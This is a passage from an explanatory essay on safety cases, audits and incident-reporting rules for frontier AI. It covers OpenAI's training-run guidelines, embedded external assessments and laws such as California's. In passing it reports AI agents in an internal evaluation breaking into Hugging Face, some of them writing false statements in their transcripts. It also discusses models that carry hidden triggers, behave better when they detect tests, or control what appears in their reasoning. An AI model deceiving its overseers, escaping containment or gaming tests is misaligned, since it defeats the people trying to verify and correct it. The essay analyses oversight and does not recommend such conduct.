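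2. **Fewer than one summary in 1,000 is misleading.** Testers checked 3,000 summaries and found none that were, which supports this figure at the 95 per cent level.
3. **Loan officers notice nine misleading summaries out of ten.** In a trial they caught 180 out of 200.
4. **The assistant and the officers will perform in use as they did in the tests.** The lender took the test letters from its own recent applications, and the officers worked under normal conditions.

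The arithmetic supports the main claim. Fifty thousand letters would produce at most 50 misleading summaries, and the officers would miss five of them.

The model's opacity leaves a gap in the fourth step. The lender can show that the letters were typical, but not that the model has no hidden trigger, or that it did not detect the tests and behave better in them. A reviewer could read the code of a hand-written program and confirm that no phrase gets special treatment. If somebody sold a trigger phrase that always produced a favourable summary, and 200 applicants a year used it, the officers would miss about 20 of them, four times the limit, even though all the evidence in the case would still be true.

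The lender could narrow the gap by relying more on evidence that doesn't depend on the model. For example, it might have officers read the original letter whenever a loan is above a certain size. This is reasonable for a lender, which can check a decision before it pays out, but there is often no time to check a car's decision before the car acts on it. The National Academies committee observes that a doctor commonly remains responsible for the patient when medical AI is used, whereas many safety-critical sectors expect a manufacturer to show that a system is safe without human intervention.

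### OpenAI's cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.) OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

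According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a safety case should cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, the sandbox that contains the model, and live monitoring. Developers should look for training tasks that reward cheating and fix them. If nobody answers a high-priority alarm within a set time, the training run should pause automatically. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the safety case, the company should start a plan for pausing every affected run.

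Some of these measures respond to the summer's failures. In June, OpenAI's staff looked into an alarm and decided that the evaluation could continue. Under the new guidelines, a senior leader is personally responsible for a run's safety case and for the response to incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. That would preserve evidence but would not stop an agent from writing something false, as some did in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and to set a level at which they stop. If the measurement is reliable, the fourth step in the lender's case would depend less on guesswork.

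The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or by customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews for those stages too and says that the company has introduced safety cases. It also says that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. The company relies heavily on containment during research because it can't yet depend on a model's good behaviour to prevent harm.

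That is a sensible way to build a case, because engineers can test a network barrier much more directly than a model's intentions. This approach becomes harder once the model is in use, since a useful agent needs access to other systems. OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case, so outsiders can judge the plan but not the strength of any particular argument.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod case

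Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a competent safety case should have identified the danger, but that the work had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years.

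The usual response is to have someone else challenge the safety case. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a member of another team reportedly looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the training run.

This should catch some mistakes that the training team would miss, but a second reader alone isn't enough. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser approved the work without properly checking it. OpenAI's dissenters and leaders also all work for OpenAI, which loses time and perhaps market share when they stop a run. They and anybody brought in from outside would need time, expertise and the raw evidence to mount a serious challenge.

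### What an auditor can establish

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets them see:

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and records | Whether the company has a procedure and documents its use | Whether the procedure works and the records are complete |
| The model's interface | How often the model fails the auditor's tests | Rare triggers, and failures the auditor didn't think to test for |
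| Training data and logs | Whether the data the auditor searches contain visible faults, and what the model did in recorded runs | What harmless-looking data taught the model, and what the logs omit |
| Weights | Whether the file matches a trusted copy, and whether it shows known signs of tampering | Whether a clean result means there is nothing to find |
| Code, infrastructure and staff | Whether the company reported all its tests, and whether its safeguards were switched on | Why the model behaves as it does |

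More access removes secrecy, but the model remains opaque even at the level of access in the last row. An auditor at that level can still settle many questions that don't require understanding the weights. For example, OpenAI took a long time to understand the Hugging Face intrusion largely because staff had misjudged alarms. An auditor who could read internal messages and talk to anyone might have found that out without examining the model.

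Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it.
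- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, using saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains. It will also see documents from OpenAI's safety cases.
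- **Goodfire** will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's four claims resemble a safety case, and the last one has the same weakness as the lender's fourth step. OpenAI itself says that GPT-6 Astra has more control than its predecessor over what appears in its chain of thought. The third claim depends on logs and on someone recognising attempted subversion in them. With access to the data and monitoring systems, Apollo can test these claims far better than an outsider, but it can't prove that no such reasoning escaped notice.

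The arrangements give assessors much less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

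Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can approve the members of some teams and may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. But METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has.

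The rules for publication matter as much as access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but may report that OpenAI refused to do so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models may be the most important, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation.

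thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety rules. Of all the questions an auditor could ask, that may be the easiest to answer, because it calls for ordinary records and interviews. The limits come from the agreements and not from neural networks, so OpenAI could change them. It says that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

### Rules for reporting incidents

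Some laws limit companies' discretion over what outsiders learn. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

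The California deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so the rule does not penalize slow detection. If the Hugging Face intrusion qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July when it identified its own agents, the deadline would have been 4 August. The 55 days between staff first seeing the message board and that discovery would not have counted.

The definition is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer has to decide whether an incident qualifies before knowing much about its cause. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging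 Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. The National Academies committee recommends similar reporting for safety-critical systems that use machine learning, with an independent body to analyse the causes and a way to make manufacturers fix them. Under such a rule, the agents' message board and the failure of OpenAI's internal service in early July could have prompted reports before anyone outside the company was harmed.

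### Audit duties without agreed methods

Governments have also begun to call for audits. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, and California has chosen a registry of AI auditors. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI cites its commitments under the accord as one reason for the November assessments.

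A legal duty makes it harder for a company to refuse an audit, and a registry could help clients identify auditors and discover conflicts of interest. But neither specifies which tests an auditor should run, how many, or what result should count as a failure. Without agreement on these points, two honest auditors could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and a company could hire the one whose methods suited it.

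Agreed methods do exist for auditing how a company manages its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for that management, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies against it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says its approach draws on ISO 42001. Such an audit can establish that a company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and follows up problems. This may well be useful, since Serban and colleagues' survey found that many teams neglected basic practices of this kind. But a company could pass the audit even if its model contained a backdoor.

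Audits of the models themselves are at an early stage. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI told the US public radio network NPR there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, as saying that they lacked "good approaches" for understanding what many AI agents are doing together. A year earlier, the National Academies committee concluded that machine learning in safety-critical systems needed new standards and testing methods.

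The companies themselves want common rules, partly for commercial reasons. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for industry standards so that developers who take longer over safety don't lose out to faster rivals. OpenAI also proposed making safeguards compulsory before systems pass successive levels of capability. Like a mature standard, this would set stricter demands at each level. But DO-178C also specifies what a developer must show at each level, and there is no agreed list of that kind for frontier models. Unless somebody writes one by 2028, an auditor in Illinois could use ISO's methods to check a developer's management, but would have to choose tests for its models without a common standard.
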